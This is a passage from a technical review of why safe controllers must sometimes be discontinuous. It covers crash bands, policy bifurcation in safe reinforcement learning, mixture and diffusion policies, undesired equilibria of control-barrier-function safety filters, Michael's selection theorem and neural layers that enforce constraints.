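Now suppose the controller is Lipschitz with constant L and steers safely past the wall from y = 1 and y = −1. The lateral position at the wall depends continuously on the starting position. It is at least 1 for the start at 1 and at most −1 for the start at −1, so some start in between reaches the wall at 0, its middle. Trajectories can't cross, so they reach the wall in the same left-to-right order in which they started. The starts that crash therefore form a single interval, the crash band.

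Two vehicles that start at the edges of this band are 2 units apart when they reach the wall. On the way there, they are always at the same distance from it, so their lateral speeds differ by at most L times the gap between them. The gap can grow by a factor of at most exp(Ld), so

width of the crash band ≥ 2exp(−Ld).

For L = 1 this is about 0.45, and for L = 5 about 0.001. The speed limit gives a sharper bound, because the gap can't grow faster than 2 per unit of time. For L ≥ 1, the smallest possible width is (2/L)exp(−1 − L(d − 1)). The controller that sets the lateral speed to Ly, cut off at −1 and 1, achieves this width. The last column below assumes that test starting positions are chosen uniformly between −1 and 1.

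| L | 2exp(−Ld) | Smallest width under the speed limit | Chance that 1,000 random starts all miss the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | practically zero |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0005 | 78% |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% |

With only 100 random starts, the chance of missing the band is already 55 per cent at L = 5. A steep controller can therefore pass a large random test even though it is certain to crash from some starts. Limiting L during training, a common way to make a network easier to verify, widens the band.

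A directed search finds the crash much faster. The tester takes one start that passes on the left and one that passes on the right, and runs the vehicle from the midpoint. If the vehicle doesn't crash, the midpoint replaces the start that passed on the same side. Each such run halves the interval between the two starts, which always contains the whole crash band. Even for L = 20, the search hits a band of the smallest possible width within 21 runs.

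### Policy bifurcation in safe reinforcement learning

Zou and colleagues brought this problem to safe reinforcement learning and named it policy bifurcation. They describe their work as the first to identify the mechanism, although it already appears in control theory, in the examples of Sontag's dog and Braun and Kellett's obstacle. They add a training method, a test on a real robot, and theorems for policies with a time limit.

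Their proofs depend on a lemma about a Lipschitz policy for a Lipschitz plant. Suppose the policy keeps every trajectory safe and brings every starting state into a goal region by time T, and every loop in that region can shrink to a point without touching an obstacle. Then every loop in the set of states and times that the policy can reach can also shrink to a point without touching an obstacle. Following the safe trajectories to time T moves the loop into the goal region, where it can then shrink to a point.

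Two theorems follow, one about performance and one about feasibility. First, if the best trajectories from different starts pass an obstacle on both sides, so that together they form a loop around it, no continuous policy can reproduce them. Second, if the set of starts contains a loop around the obstacle and the goal region does not, no continuous policy reaches the goal safely and on time from every start.

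Zou and colleagues tested their method, multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), on two simulated driving tasks. In Bypass, a car must steer around a stationary obstacle on its path and then return to the path. In Encounter, another vehicle approaches from the left at constant speed, and the car must either accelerate to pass first or brake to let it go. The baselines were two standard algorithms that train continuous policies, soft actor-critic (SAC) and its distributional variant, DSAC. On randomly chosen starts, MUPO and DSAC earned similar rewards, and both seemed to satisfy the safety constraints.

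The difference appeared when Zou and colleagues chose the starts deliberately. In Bypass, they started the car on the centre line and 0.01 metres to either side. The MUPO policy switched abruptly from one side to the other, while the DSAC policy changed its steering smoothly, which led to constraint violations. Near the centre line, the continuous policies average left and right steering and go straight. In Encounter, they similarly pass through intermediate accelerations between passing first and yielding. Zou and colleagues attribute the absence of failures on random starts to the tiny share of starts that fail, as expected if the crash band is narrow.

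In another test, a warehouse robot followed a straight line at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to either side but hit it when it started in the centre. It avoided the obstacle from every starting position tested when it used the bifurcated policy.

### When the jump is forced and when it only saves effort

The paper's abstract claims more than its theorems prove. It says that a feasible policy must bifurcate wherever the obstacle-free state space contains a loop that can't be shrunk to a point. But a policy that always passes an obstacle on the left can be continuous and safe, and Zou and colleagues draw such a policy to illustrate lost performance. Their infeasibility theorem requires starting states all around the obstacle, so it doesn't apply to a car that always approaches from the same end of the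 road.

In the vehicle and wall example, let the starts range from −a to a. If d ≥ 1 + a, a controller that always steers fully left clears the wall from every start, and it is continuous with L = 0. If d is smaller, the two extreme starts have to pass on opposite sides, so every continuous controller crashes from some start. A safe route from the centre requires d ≥ 1. The jump is therefore forced exactly when 1 ≤ d < 1 + a. For a = 1, this range is 1 ≤ d < 2.

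At d = 3, by contrast, a continuous controller can avoid the wall, but from some starts it steers farther than necessary. A vehicle that starts at −0.9 could pass on the right after moving 0.1 units sideways, but the one-sided rule makes it cross the whole width of the wall. The rule can also fail from starts that the designer did not plan for. A vehicle that starts at −2.5 has a free road ahead, but steering fully left takes it to 0.5, and it hits the wall. If starts can lie anywhere across a wide plain, every continuous controller crashes from some start, whatever d is.

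The wall example also shows that a jump can be forced even when the starting points do not surround the obstacle. The infeasibility theorem does not apply here because the starting points, from −1 to 1, form a segment. Its underlying lemma does apply, because at d = 1.5 every safe controller must send some trajectories past each end of the wall.

In Bypass, a continuous policy that always passes on the left might have been safe if the car has enough distance and steering to do so from its rightmost start. Zou and colleagues' theorems don't settle whether it does, and the crashes of the trained continuous policies don't rule it out. In Encounter, a policy that always yields is also continuous, and it works if the car can brake in time from every start. If the car has to go first from some starts because it is already too close to the crossing, and has to yield from others, then any safe policy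 must jump between the two.

Both theorems also assume that the system reaches the goal in time. A robot that can stand still can satisfy the safety constraint with a continuous policy of never moving. For such a robot, the infeasibility theorem rules out both staying safe and arriving on time, but it does not predict a collision. The warehouse robot crashed because it was already moving towards the obstacle and kept going.

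### Networks that choose between routes

MUPO produces the jump with a mixture policy. At each state, the network outputs two steering commands, each the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and a weight for each. The controller applies the command with the larger weight. The commands and weights vary continuously with the state, but the choice between commands switches abruptly where the weights are equal. A network could also imitate a jump with one very steep function. Zou and colleagues discourage this by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, so that abrupt changes come from the choice between commands.

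Training has to preserve both options. Reinforcement learning algorithms of this type fit the policy to a target distribution that favours high-value actions. Minimizing reverse KL divergence, the usual measure of fit, tends to produce a policy that concentrates on one good action and neglects the others. Forward KL divergence penalizes a policy that leaves out any good action. MUPO starts with both divergences and gradually reduces the weight of the forward term to zero.

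None of this proves that the trained policy is safe. MUPO handles collisions by subtracting a large penalty from the reward, so the network could still learn to switch in the wrong place. In the wall example, both routes are safe at distance s from the wall only where |y| ≤ s − 1. At the starting distance of 1.5, this limit is |y| ≤ 0.5, so a policy that switches at y = 0.7 sends the vehicle right when y is between 0.5 and 0.7, where only the left route is safe.

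Diffusion and flow-matching policies, now common in robotics, turn random numbers into actions, so the same state can produce a left turn on one occasion and a right turn on another. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) shows that this randomness moves the problem from the state to the random input. Suppose the safe actions at some state form two separate groups, left turns and right turns, and the action depends continuously on the random input. If some inputs produce a left turn and others a right turn, then the policy has a positive probability of producing a forbidden action in between.

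Soh and Lim also bound this probability from below. In the simplest case, the random input is Gaussian, the two groups are equally likely and a gap of width 2W separates them. If the action's Lipschitz constant with respect to the random input is L, at least a fraction 2Φ(W/L) − 1 of the actions is forbidden, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is about 8 per cent for W/L = 0.1 and about 0.8 per cent for W/L = 0.01. Making the network ten times steeper therefore reduces the failures only about tenfold, whereas the crash band in the wall example shrinks exponentially with steepness. They see two ways to reduce these failures. The policy can drop one of the groups, which means always passing on the same side, or the designer can add a discrete choice between them.

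*Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy* (2026) compares a mixture policy with other learned policies on a real robot that passes an obstacle on the left or right. With the mixture policy, the left and right routes separated soon after the motion began, whereas the baseline's routes overlapped until about step 17. With a diffusion policy, the robot never started to move in 20 per cent of the trials. In *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026), an expert planner lists every combination of left and right for the obstacles that matter. There are 2^N combinations for N obstacles, so five obstacles give 32.

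A discrete choice can also cause problems if the robot makes it afresh at every step. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) compares a learned policy with a simple rule that always picks the candidate route closest to the goal. In one comparison, the two travelled almost the same distance (5.7 and 5.9 metres), but the simple rule changed route 55 times and took 143 steps, while the learned policy changed route 10 times and took 98 steps. In another case, repeated switching under the simple rule led the robot to hit an obstacle. The paper attributes the switching partly to the rule's lack of memory, for which hysteresis is the standard remedy.

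### Stalling instead of crashing

A robot that can stop can fail to reach its goal without hitting the obstacle. A safety filter built on a control barrier function changes the command of a nominal controller as little as the barrier inequality permits. If the inequality can hold strictly at every safe state and the plant is control-affine, the filtered controller is locally Lipschitz and the safe set is forward invariant. The basin argument then implies that, when the obstacle is bounded, the robot never reaches the goal from some starting states. Because the filter also prevents collisions, the robot stays safe from those states but ends up away from the goal, often at a standstill.

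In a typical case, the plant is again x' = −x + u with the goal at the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 2 is centred at (0, 4). The nominal command u = 0 sends the robot straight towards the goal, so a robot that starts directly above the obstacle heads straight down into it. At the edge, the filter cancels the downward velocity. The robot has no sideways velocity, so it stops at (0, 6).

Such a resting point is called an undesired equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) characterizes these points exactly. They all lie on the boundary of the safe set, at states where the filter's correction cancels the nominal velocity. If the robot can move in any direction and the filter weights all directions equally, these are the boundary states where the nominal velocity points perpendicularly into the obstacle. Their location does not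 depend on which barrier function describes the safe set or on how fast the inequality lets h fall, so changing either one doesn't remove them.

In the plane, we can also count the undesired equilibria. A fuller version of the Poincaré–Hopf theorem assigns +1 to each attracting equilibrium and −1 to each saddle, and the total must equal the Euler characteristic, which is 0 for a disc with one hole. The goal contributes +1, so the undesired equilibria must add up to −1, which means at least one always exists. This agrees with Mestres and colleagues' result that planar systems with a bounded unsafe set have 2l − 1 undesired equilibria, of which l are saddles, for some l ≥ 1. With n separate obstacles in a disc-shaped arena, the same calculation shows that there must be at least n saddles.

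How much a stall matters depends on its type. The point (0, 6) is a saddle, and only robots that start exactly on the line above the obstacle stop there. A robot at the edge of the obstacle, at an angle φ from the top, slides around it at the rate φ' = 2 sin φ. It takes 3.8 units of time to reach the side of the obstacle from φ = 0.001 radians, and 7.3 from a millionth of a radian. A small disturbance usually frees the robot, though it may lose time. If the robot has a deadline of 3 units of time to reach the side, it fails when it starts in a strip about 0.02 wide along the edge. This width shrinks exponentially with the time allowed, much as the crash band does.

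An attracting equilibrium is worse, because nearby robots return to it after a disturbance. Braun and Kellett's rounded square at (2, 0) produces one if a filter keeps the robot out of the square and the nominal controller again heads straight for the goal. The back of the square is flatter than the circle around the goal that touches it there, so a robot that slides sideways along the back moves away from the goal, and the nominal controller pulls it back to the middle. The saddles at the two rear corners bring the total to three undesired equilibria, which the counting rule allows for l = 2.

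A better nominal controller cannot always solve this. Mestres and colleagues construct a nonconvex obstacle for which an attracting undesired equilibrium exists with every stabilizing nominal controller. They also find attracting undesired equilibria for convex safe sets, which have no obstacle in the middle. The basin argument does not imply that these equilibria must exist, so they come from the filter or the nominal controller.

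A related design computes the smallest action that satisfies the barrier inequality and adds a Lyapunov inequality, which the controller may violate with a penalty weighted by p. Tan and Dimarogonas, in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, found that this design can also create equilibria inside the safe set, away from any obstacle. For the plant x' = x + u, which drifts away from the goal when u = 0, these equilibria lie √(2/p) from the goal. Raising p from 2 to 200 brings them from 1 unit away to 0.1, but the equilibrium behind the round obstacle at (0, 4) stays at (0, 6) for every positive p.

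Tan and Dimarogonas then modify the design to start from a nominal controller that already stabilizes the goal. This removes all the interior equilibria and one type of boundary equilibrium without weakening the safety guarantee. However, no modification can make a locally Lipschitz filtered controller reach the goal from every starting point around a bounded obstacle.

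## Convex sets of safe actions and continuous choice

The shape of the free space around an obstacle forces a controller to jump between actions. The set of safe actions at each state can also force a jump, even when the safe states form a disc with no obstacle in it. Let K(x) be the set of actions that satisfy the safety condition at state x. For a control barrier function h and a set U of available actions, K(x) contains every u in U for which h changes at a rate of at least −α(h(x)).

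A controller that satisfies the condition is a selection of K, meaning a rule that picks one action from K(x) at every state. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) points out that K may have no continuous selection even if K(x) is nonempty at every state.

### Michael's selection theorem

In 1956 Ernest Michael showed that, for states in ℝⁿ and actions in ℝᵐ, K has a continuous selection if every K(x) is nonempty, closed and convex, and K is lower hemicontinuous. Lower hemicontinuity means that, for every open set of actions, the states x at which K(x) contains one of those actions form an open set. So if u is safe at x, every state close enough to x has a safe action close to u. Michael's later paper *Convex structures and continuous selections* gives this definition under the other common name, lower semicontinuity. Repovš and Semenov (2014), in *Continuous selections of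 multivalued mappings*, give the general version of the theorem, in which the values of K can lie in any Banach space. They note that researchers cite it about ten times as often as any other selection theorem.

The usual proof uses each condition at a different step.

1. Fix a tolerance ε and choose a safe action at every state. By lower hemicontinuity, an action chosen at x is still within ε of some safe action at all states near x.
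2. Blend the chosen actions with weights that vary continuously with the state. Because K(x) is convex, the blend is also within ε of K(x).
3. Repeat with smaller and smaller ε, keeping each new function close to the last one. The limit is continuous, and because K(x) is closed, the limit lies in K(x).

Strict safety conditions produce sets that exclude their boundary and so are not closed. Gourdel and Mâagli (2016) prove in *A convex-valued selection theorem with a non-separable Banach space* that continuous choice does not require closed sets when the sets are finite-dimensional, as sets of actions normally are.

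Even if the safe actions in each state form a convex set, there may be no continuous controller that always chooses a safe action. Suppose a vehicle moves alongside a wall at a fixed speed v, which is negative in reverse, on a road that slopes towards the wall. With steering u, its distance y from the wall changes at the rate vu − |v|. When it touches the wall, it needs u ≥ 1 if it is driving forwards and u ≤ −1 if it is reversing. At v = 0, every u is safe. All these sets are closed and convex, but the action 0 is safe at v = 0 and no action near it is safe at any other speed. At the wall, a safe controller must choose u ≥ 1 for every positive v and u ≤ −1 for every negative v, so it cannot be continuous at v = 0.

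The problem arises at v = 0, where no action moves the vehicle away from the wall. Konda and colleagues prove that a continuous selection exists if every state has a strictly safe action, meaning one that satisfies all the constraints with some margin. Their theorem assumes a continuous control-affine plant and covers linear limits on the actions as well as many curved ones. To see why the margin helps, let u be any safe action at x and w a strictly safe one. Moving u slightly toward w gives a strictly safe action, which remains safe at nearby states. Those states therefore have safe actions close to u, as lower hemicontinuity requires.

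The same argument works for other kinds of safety condition. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses it for conditions on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. *Optimal Safety for Constrained Differential Inclusions using Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (2022) applies Michael's theorem to plants whose state and action determine only a set of possible velocities.

### Artstein's construction

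When the barrier inequality can hold strictly everywhere, a more direct construction gives a smooth controller. It follows an argument Zvi Artstein published in 1983, and de Sa and Ames write it out for control barrier functions.

1. At each safe state q, choose an action u_q that satisfies the inequality strictly. Because the plant is continuous, u_q also works in some neighbourhood V_q of q.
2. Choose smooth weights ψ_q(x) that are nonnegative, add up to 1 at every state, and are zero outside V_q. Near any given state, only finitely many of them are nonzero. Such a family is called a partition of unity.
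3. Let the controller apply the weighted average κ(x) = Σ ψ_q(x)u_q.
4. The plant is control-affine, so the rate of h under κ(x) is the same weighted average of its rates under the individual u_q. Each of those with a nonzero weight exceeds −α(h(x)), so their average does too.

For example, take the plant x' = x + u with the safe set −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, h = 1 − x² and α(r) = r. The inequality holds strictly when the margin 1 − 3x² − 2xu is positive. The action 0 works for |x| < 0.57, −2 works from x = 0 to x = 1, and +2 works from x = −1 to x = 0. Let the weight of −2 rise linearly from 0 at x = 0.1 to 1 at x = 0.5, define the weight of +2 symmetrically for x < 0, and give the remaining weight to the action 0. At x = 0.3, the actions 0 and −2 have equal weight, so the controller applies −1. The margin is 0.73 for 0 and 1.93 for −2, and the blend's margin is their average, 1.33. These linear weights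 make the controller continuous, and smooth weights would make it smooth.

The construction also works when actions are limited to a convex set U, because a weighted average of actions in U is also in U. It fails without strict inequality, because an action that satisfies the inequality with equality at q may violate it at states arbitrarily close to q. Every steering action does this for the vehicle at the wall when v = 0.

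### When the safe actions form a convex set

For a control-affine plant, the barrier inequality is affine in the action, so at each state the actions that satisfy it form a half-space, all of ℝᵐ or the empty set. Intersecting this set with a convex U gives a convex K(x). Adding more barrier functions keeps K(x) convex but can make it empty, for example when every action that avoids one obstacle leads into another.

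This pattern fails for gears and on-off thrusters because U is then finite. A continuous function from a connected set of states to a finite set is constant, so a continuous gear-selection rule on such a set would choose the same gear in every state.

Plants that are not affine in the action can cause the same problem. Suppose a boat moves at speed 1 and its action is its heading θ, so its velocity is (cos θ, sin θ). Headings of 10 and 350 degrees both point roughly north, but their average, 180 degrees, points south. Treating the velocity as the action u makes the plant affine but moves the difficulty to the action set U, which is then a circle and therefore not convex.

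In discrete time, even a linear plant can have a nonconvex K(x), because the condition concerns where the next step ends. For example, suppose a robot with x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k is at (0, −1.5), south of a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at the origin. If safety means only that no step ends inside the obstacle, the actions (1.2, 1.5) and (−1.2, 1.5) are both safe, because they take the robot to either side of it. Their average, (0, 1.5), takes the robot to the obstacle's centre. In continuous time, the barrier condition for a robot with x' = u gives a half-space of actions at every state outside this obstacle.

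A continuous selection can exist even when K(x) is nonconvex. For example, the discrete-time robot can choose u = 0 at every state, which is continuous and safe. Proving that a jump is unavoidable requires examining how the set of safe actions changes from state to state.

### Actions on a circle

Suppose the plant x' = x + u on the real line can use only the actions −1 and +1. At x = 1 it must use −1, and at x = −1 it must use +1. A continuous controller would have to output 0 somewhere between these two states, but 0 is not available.

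De Sa and Ames study this plant in the plane, with actions of length exactly 1 and the unit disc as the safe set. The function h = 1 − |x|² is a control barrier function, since u = −x/|x| keeps the state in the disc from every starting point except the centre, where any initial action is safe. At a boundary state, h changes at the rate −2(1 + x·u). This is negative unless x·u = −1, so u = −x is the only safe action there.

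Suppose a continuous controller existed. As x travels once round a circle of radius r about the centre, the action turns a whole number of times. For r = 1 it turns once, because u = −x. For very small r it barely changes, so it turns zero times. But the action varies continuously and never vanishes, so the number of turns cannot change as r grows from 0 to 1, and no such controller can exist. Equivalently, −u would be a retraction of the disc onto its boundary, meaning a continuous map that leaves every boundary point fixed, and a disc has no such map. De Sa and Ames obtain the same result from their general theorem, using the outward field Z(x) = x, which the plant could match only with u = 0.

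Allowing every action of length at most 1 removes the obstruction. The controller u = −x is then available, which is continuous with Lipschitz constant 1 and makes the velocity zero everywhere. At the boundary, −x is still the only safe action and is not strictly safe, so the theorem of Konda and colleagues does not apply. Michael's conditions nevertheless hold, because this action varies continuously along the boundary. Having a strictly safe action at every state is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a continuous choice.

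The obstruction arises because U excludes the action 0. Suppose U contains every other action of length at most 1, as with an engine that can throttle down but not shut off. Dividing a continuous controller's action by its length gives a continuous controller whose actions lie on the circle and which still applies −x at the boundary. The obstruction therefore remains, however low the engine can throttle.

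The rule u = −x/|x| is discontinuous only at the centre of the disc, but it drives the state there. A state that starts at a distance of 0.5 reaches the centre after about 0.69 units of time. It can't stay there, because every available action moves it away, and the rule then pushes it straight back.

### Safe actions in two separate pieces

In the second counterexample, some action satisfies the barrier inequality strictly at every safe state. Mestres and Cortés adapt Sontag's one-variable example to the plane. The plant is

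x' = xP(x, u), y' = yP(x, u), where P(x, u) = ((u − 1)² − (x − 1))((u + 1)² + (x − 2)).

The safe set is the disc x² + y² ≤ 10, with h = 10 − x² − y². The state always moves straight towards the origin or straight away from it. On the boundary h changes at the rate −20P, so an action is safe there exactly when P ≤ 0. This happens in two intervals:

- for x ≤ 2, when u is within √(2 − x) of −1;
- for x ≥ 1, when u is within √(x − 1) of 1.

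At a boundary state with x = 1.5, the safe actions lie between −1.71 and −0.29 or between 0.29 and 1.71. Under u = 1 and u = −1, h rises at a rate of 35, but under their average, u = 0, it falls at a rate of 5 and the state leaves the disc.

On the upper half of the boundary, which runs from x = −√10 to x = √10, only the interval around −1 exists at the left end, and only the interval around 1 exists at the right end. Both exist between x = 1 and x = 2, where the gap between them is never narrower than 2 − √2, or about 0.59. A continuous controller would have to take a value in this gap at some boundary state, and the state would leave the disc from there. So no continuous controller keeps the disc forward invariant, even though h is a strict control barrier function. Mestres and Cortés note that the example meets every hypothesis of the positive theorems except that the plant be control-affine.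 Artstein's construction fails at its fourth step, because the value of P at an average of two actions is not the average of its values at each.

The tests based on the Euler characteristic don't detect this plant, because it can match every continuous test field in at least one state. If the field has a zero in the disc, some action makes P zero there. If it has no zeros in the disc, it must point directly away from the origin at some boundary state, and a suitable action matches it there because P can be made as large as needed. The obstruction appears only in the set of safe state-action pairs, not in the velocities the plant can produce. As in the one-variable example, a single switch at x = 1.5 overcomes the obstruction.

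### Networks that satisfy convex constraints by construction

Many recent architectures add a final layer that turns a network's raw output into an allowed action. If the set of allowed actions is convex, this layer can usually be continuous. Min and Azizan introduced the simplest case, HardNet, in 2024, and *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) summarizes it. HardNet handles affine constraints A(x)u ≤ b(x) with an explicit formula that corrects the violated constraints by moving the output parallel to the boundaries of the satisfied ones. The rows of A(x) must be linearly independent, so there can be no more constraints than action components. If A(x) and b(x) are continuous, the corrected output is too.

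*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) instead chooses an anchor point inside a convex set and pulls each raw output along a line towards the anchor until the output is strictly inside the set. If the set changes with the state, the anchor generally has to move too. An anchor that moves continuously and always stays inside the set is already a continuous selection, so using this method in a controller assumes that the problem of continuous choice has been solved.

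*PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) handles several safety constraints of different priority. Its network projects the raw action onto one half-space after another, in an order that differs between branches. A mixture of the branches with fixed weights is continuous if each branch is, and it satisfies the constraints if every branch does, because the set of safe actions is convex. Selecting different branches at different states could make the action jump. Projecting onto one constraint can also violate another, so Wong and colleagues assume that this does not happen between two constraints with no fixed priority between them. Their navigation and manipulation tasks satisfy this assumption, but their driving task may not, so they describe safety in the driving task as empirical.

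A layer that selects its output from a list of candidates can be discontinuous even if the set of safe actions is convex. *CAffNet* (2026) allows any number of affine constraints. If the raw output violates one, the network computes candidate actions at which various groups of constraints hold with equality, discards those that violate other constraints, and picks the candidate nearest to the raw output. The candidates include a learned shift along the constraint boundary. Suppose the only constraint on a two-component action is u₁ ≤ 0 and the learned shift is 1. The layer leaves the raw output (0, 0) unchanged because it is allowed, but it moves (0.001, 0) to (0, 1), even though the nearest allowed action is (0, 0).

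Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, use a faster version of this layer for barrier conditions and acknowledge that its output may be discontinuous. They prove forward invariance for Filippov solutions, in which the velocity at a jump can be any weighted average of the limiting velocities around it. The barrier inequality is affine in the action, so the actions that satisfy it form a convex set. Each limiting action satisfies the inequality, so every weighted average of them does too, and the guarantee holds even where the controller is discontinuous.

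### Networks for nonconvex constraints

If K has no continuous selection, a network with continuous output must output an action outside K(x) at some state x, whatever its final layer does. The designer can then give up either continuity or exact satisfaction of the constraints.

*DisjunctiveNet* (2026) handles logical rules that allow a union of separate regions. It replaces the union with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, so that training can differentiate through the layer. If a car may steer left or right around an obstacle, the hull also contains the command to drive straight ahead. A controller with such a layer would need a further step to exclude that command.

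*HardNet++* (2026) repeatedly corrects the output, which converges to the allowed set in the limit under assumptions that include a nondegeneracy condition on the violated constraints. When the action is a single number and the allowed set is two separate intervals, any smooth measure of violation is zero at both ends of the gap and positive between them, so it peaks somewhere inside the gap. The slope is zero at that peak and gives no direction for the correction. The nondegeneracy condition therefore fails where the layer must move the action toward one interval or the other.

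*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) gives up continuity to enforce unions of polyhedra, which arise in discrete time when the plant is piecewise affine and the safe set is itself a union of polyhedra. A base network proposes an action, and a second network estimates its distance from each polyhedron. The layer then projects the action onto the non-empty polyhedron with the smallest estimate, so the result is allowed even if the estimates are poor. With the intervals from −1.71 to −0.29 and from 0.29 to 1.71, accurate estimates would project −0.01 onto −0.29 and 0.01 onto 0.29. The output therefore jumps by about 0.59, the width of the gap. Chung and Kousik mention that this selection is not smooth and may affect performance, though they found such cases rare. The jump doesn't affect their safety proof, which shows directly that the next state is in the safe set.

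ShardNet was tested on a double integrator, a cart controlled by its acceleration, whose safe set was a union of two polyhedra. The network had to imitate a given linear controller. With ordinary training, a network reached a mean squared error of 8 × 10⁻⁶ but often left the safe set. Repairing that network made it safe but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet was safe throughout training and reached an error of 0.3.

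In another test, a second neural network defined the safe set, which produced thousands of polyhedra instead of two. When Chung and Kousik had first verified that the set could be made forward invariant, ShardNet had no violations over ten steps from 3,000 starting states. On an unverified set, 0.67 per cent of trajectories violated the safety constraint, and in 0.17 per cent the layer found no allowed action at some step.

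A policy for a machine with gears or switches can make the discrete choice explicitly. *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients* (2026) uses one network to score the discrete options and another to propose a continuous action for each. The policy samples an option and executes the matching continuous action. The executed action can jump when the selected option changes, as with the two steering commands in MUPO.

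## Safety filters built on control barrier functions

Even when the safe actions at every state form a convex set, the action a safety filter selects can change discontinuously at states where other safe choices vary continuously. For some plants, the selected action also grows without bound.

### What the standard theorem assumes

For a control-affine plant x' = f(x) + g(x)u, h changes under the action u at the rate ∇h·f + (∇h·g)u, where the gradient ∇h is the vector of h's partial derivatives. The barrier condition requires that, at every state in some set D that contains the safe set C, an available action satisfies

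∇h·f + (∇h·g)u ≥ −α(h).

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) states the standard theorem that if h is a control barrier function, any Lipschitz controller that satisfies the barrier inequality throughout D makes C forward invariant. Kim's version requires only a locally Lipschitz controller but adds the condition that ∇h is nonzero on the boundary of C.

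The proof uses each condition once. On the boundary of C, α(h) is zero, so the inequality keeps h from decreasing. ∇h is also nonzero there, so the velocity doesn't point out of C. The Lipschitz condition makes trajectories unique, and forward invariance then follows from Nagumo's theorem. The theorem does not supply a controller, so it holds only vacuously for tasks that no continuous controller can do.

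An example from Konda and colleagues shows what can go wrong without the gradient condition. Let x' = −1, h = x³ and α(r) = 3r^(2/3) for r ≥ 0. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and h changes at the rate −3x², which equals −α(h) at every safe state. The inequality therefore holds on the whole safe set, but the state still leaves the set at speed 1. The gradient of h is zero at x = 0, so the rate of change of h is zero there even though the state is moving.

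With a stronger certificate, in which the inequality holds on an open set that contains C, Konda and colleagues' results require neither a nonzero gradient nor unique trajectories. The closed-loop system only has to be continuous for every trajectory that starts in C to stay there, even if several start from the same state. In the example, the inequality fails for x < 0, where it requires h to rise. It also fails just outside the safe set in the example that Mestres and colleagues built from Robinson's problem, where one of two trajectories from the origin leaves the set.

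### Computing the closest safe action

To derive the filter, suppose first that the nominal command is zero and actions are unrestricted. Let a = ∇h·f + α(h), the margin in the inequality when u = 0, and let b = ∇h·g, which measures how strongly the action affects h. The inequality becomes a + bu ≥ 0.

1. If a ≥ 0, the action 0 is safe, and the filter applies it.
2. If a < 0, the smallest safe action lies on the edge of the half-space and points in the direction of b. Setting u = cbᵀ and solving a + c‖b‖² = 0 gives c = −a/‖b‖².

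The minimum-norm filter is therefore

u* = 0 if a ≥ 0, and u* = −abᵀ/‖b‖² if a < 0.

In the second case its size is |a|/‖b‖. For a nominal command u_nom, the filter uses a + bu_nom in place of a and adds u_nom to the result. With several constraints there is usually no such simple formula, so the filter solves a quadratic program at every state, minimizing a quadratic function under linear constraints.

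The denominator is zero where b = 0, but the filter never divides by it there. No action changes the rate of h at such a state, so the inequality reduces to a ≥ 0, which holds because h is a control barrier function. The filter then applies 0. The difficulty arises near these states, where a may be slightly negative while b is very small, so their ratio can take almost any value.

Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that b is nonzero throughout D, a condition called relative degree one. They prove that the filter is then locally Lipschitz, provided that f, g, α and the gradient of h are. But Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023) point out in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* that the assumption never holds on a closed and bounded safe set. On such a set, h has a maximum in the interior, where its gradient and therefore b are zero.

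That zero is harmless because a = α(h) > 0 at the maximum and the filter applies 0 everywhere nearby. Zeros of b on the boundary can cause trouble, and they are common. Suppose the plant is linear, its actions can push the state in fewer independent directions than there are state variables, and the safe set is convex and bounded with a smooth boundary. Then some direction is perpendicular to every push. The boundary has a normal in every direction, so b is zero at a boundary state where the normal points in that perpendicular direction.

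### Where the filter can jump

Alyaseen and colleagues prove that the filter can be discontinuous only where a and b are both zero. A steeper α removes any such states from the interior of C. On the boundary α(h) is zero, so the remaining states are those where

∇h·f = 0 and ∇h·g = 0.

The set Z contains the boundary states at which the plant moves along the boundary whatever action the controller takes. Changing α does not change Z. Replacing h with another barrier function for the same safe set doesn't change it either, because the gradients of both functions are perpendicular to the same boundary and therefore parallel. Changing the safe set, however, can remove these states.

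The paper's main example is a double integrator, a cart with position x₁ and velocity x₂ that follows x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u. The safe set is the unit disc in the position–velocity plane, with h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Then a = α(h) − 2x₁x₂ and b = −2x₂. The set Z consists of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the cart is at rest at either end of its range.

Let α(r) = r, and consider states on the boundary near (1, 0). If the cart is moving outward, the filter applies −x₁, which approaches −1 as the state approaches (1, 0). If the cart is moving inward, the filter applies 0. The action therefore jumps at (1, 0), and by symmetry at (−1, 0), but its size never exceeds 1.

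The cart can stay in the disc without this jump. The controller u = −x₁ makes the cart move like a mass on a spring, which keeps h constant and the disc forward invariant. If a designer uses this controller as the nominal controller, the filter never intervenes.

The jump does not make the cart unsafe either. A cart that follows the boundary to (1, 0) has zero velocity there and receives zero action, so it stays at rest. States slightly outside the disc are more of a problem. At (1.01, 0), h is negative and the inequality requires it to rise, but b = 0, so no action can satisfy the inequality. At (1.01, 0.0001), a safe action exists, but the smallest in magnitude is about −100. A small measurement error near the end of the range can therefore make the filter issue a very large command or leave it with no action that satisfies the inequality.

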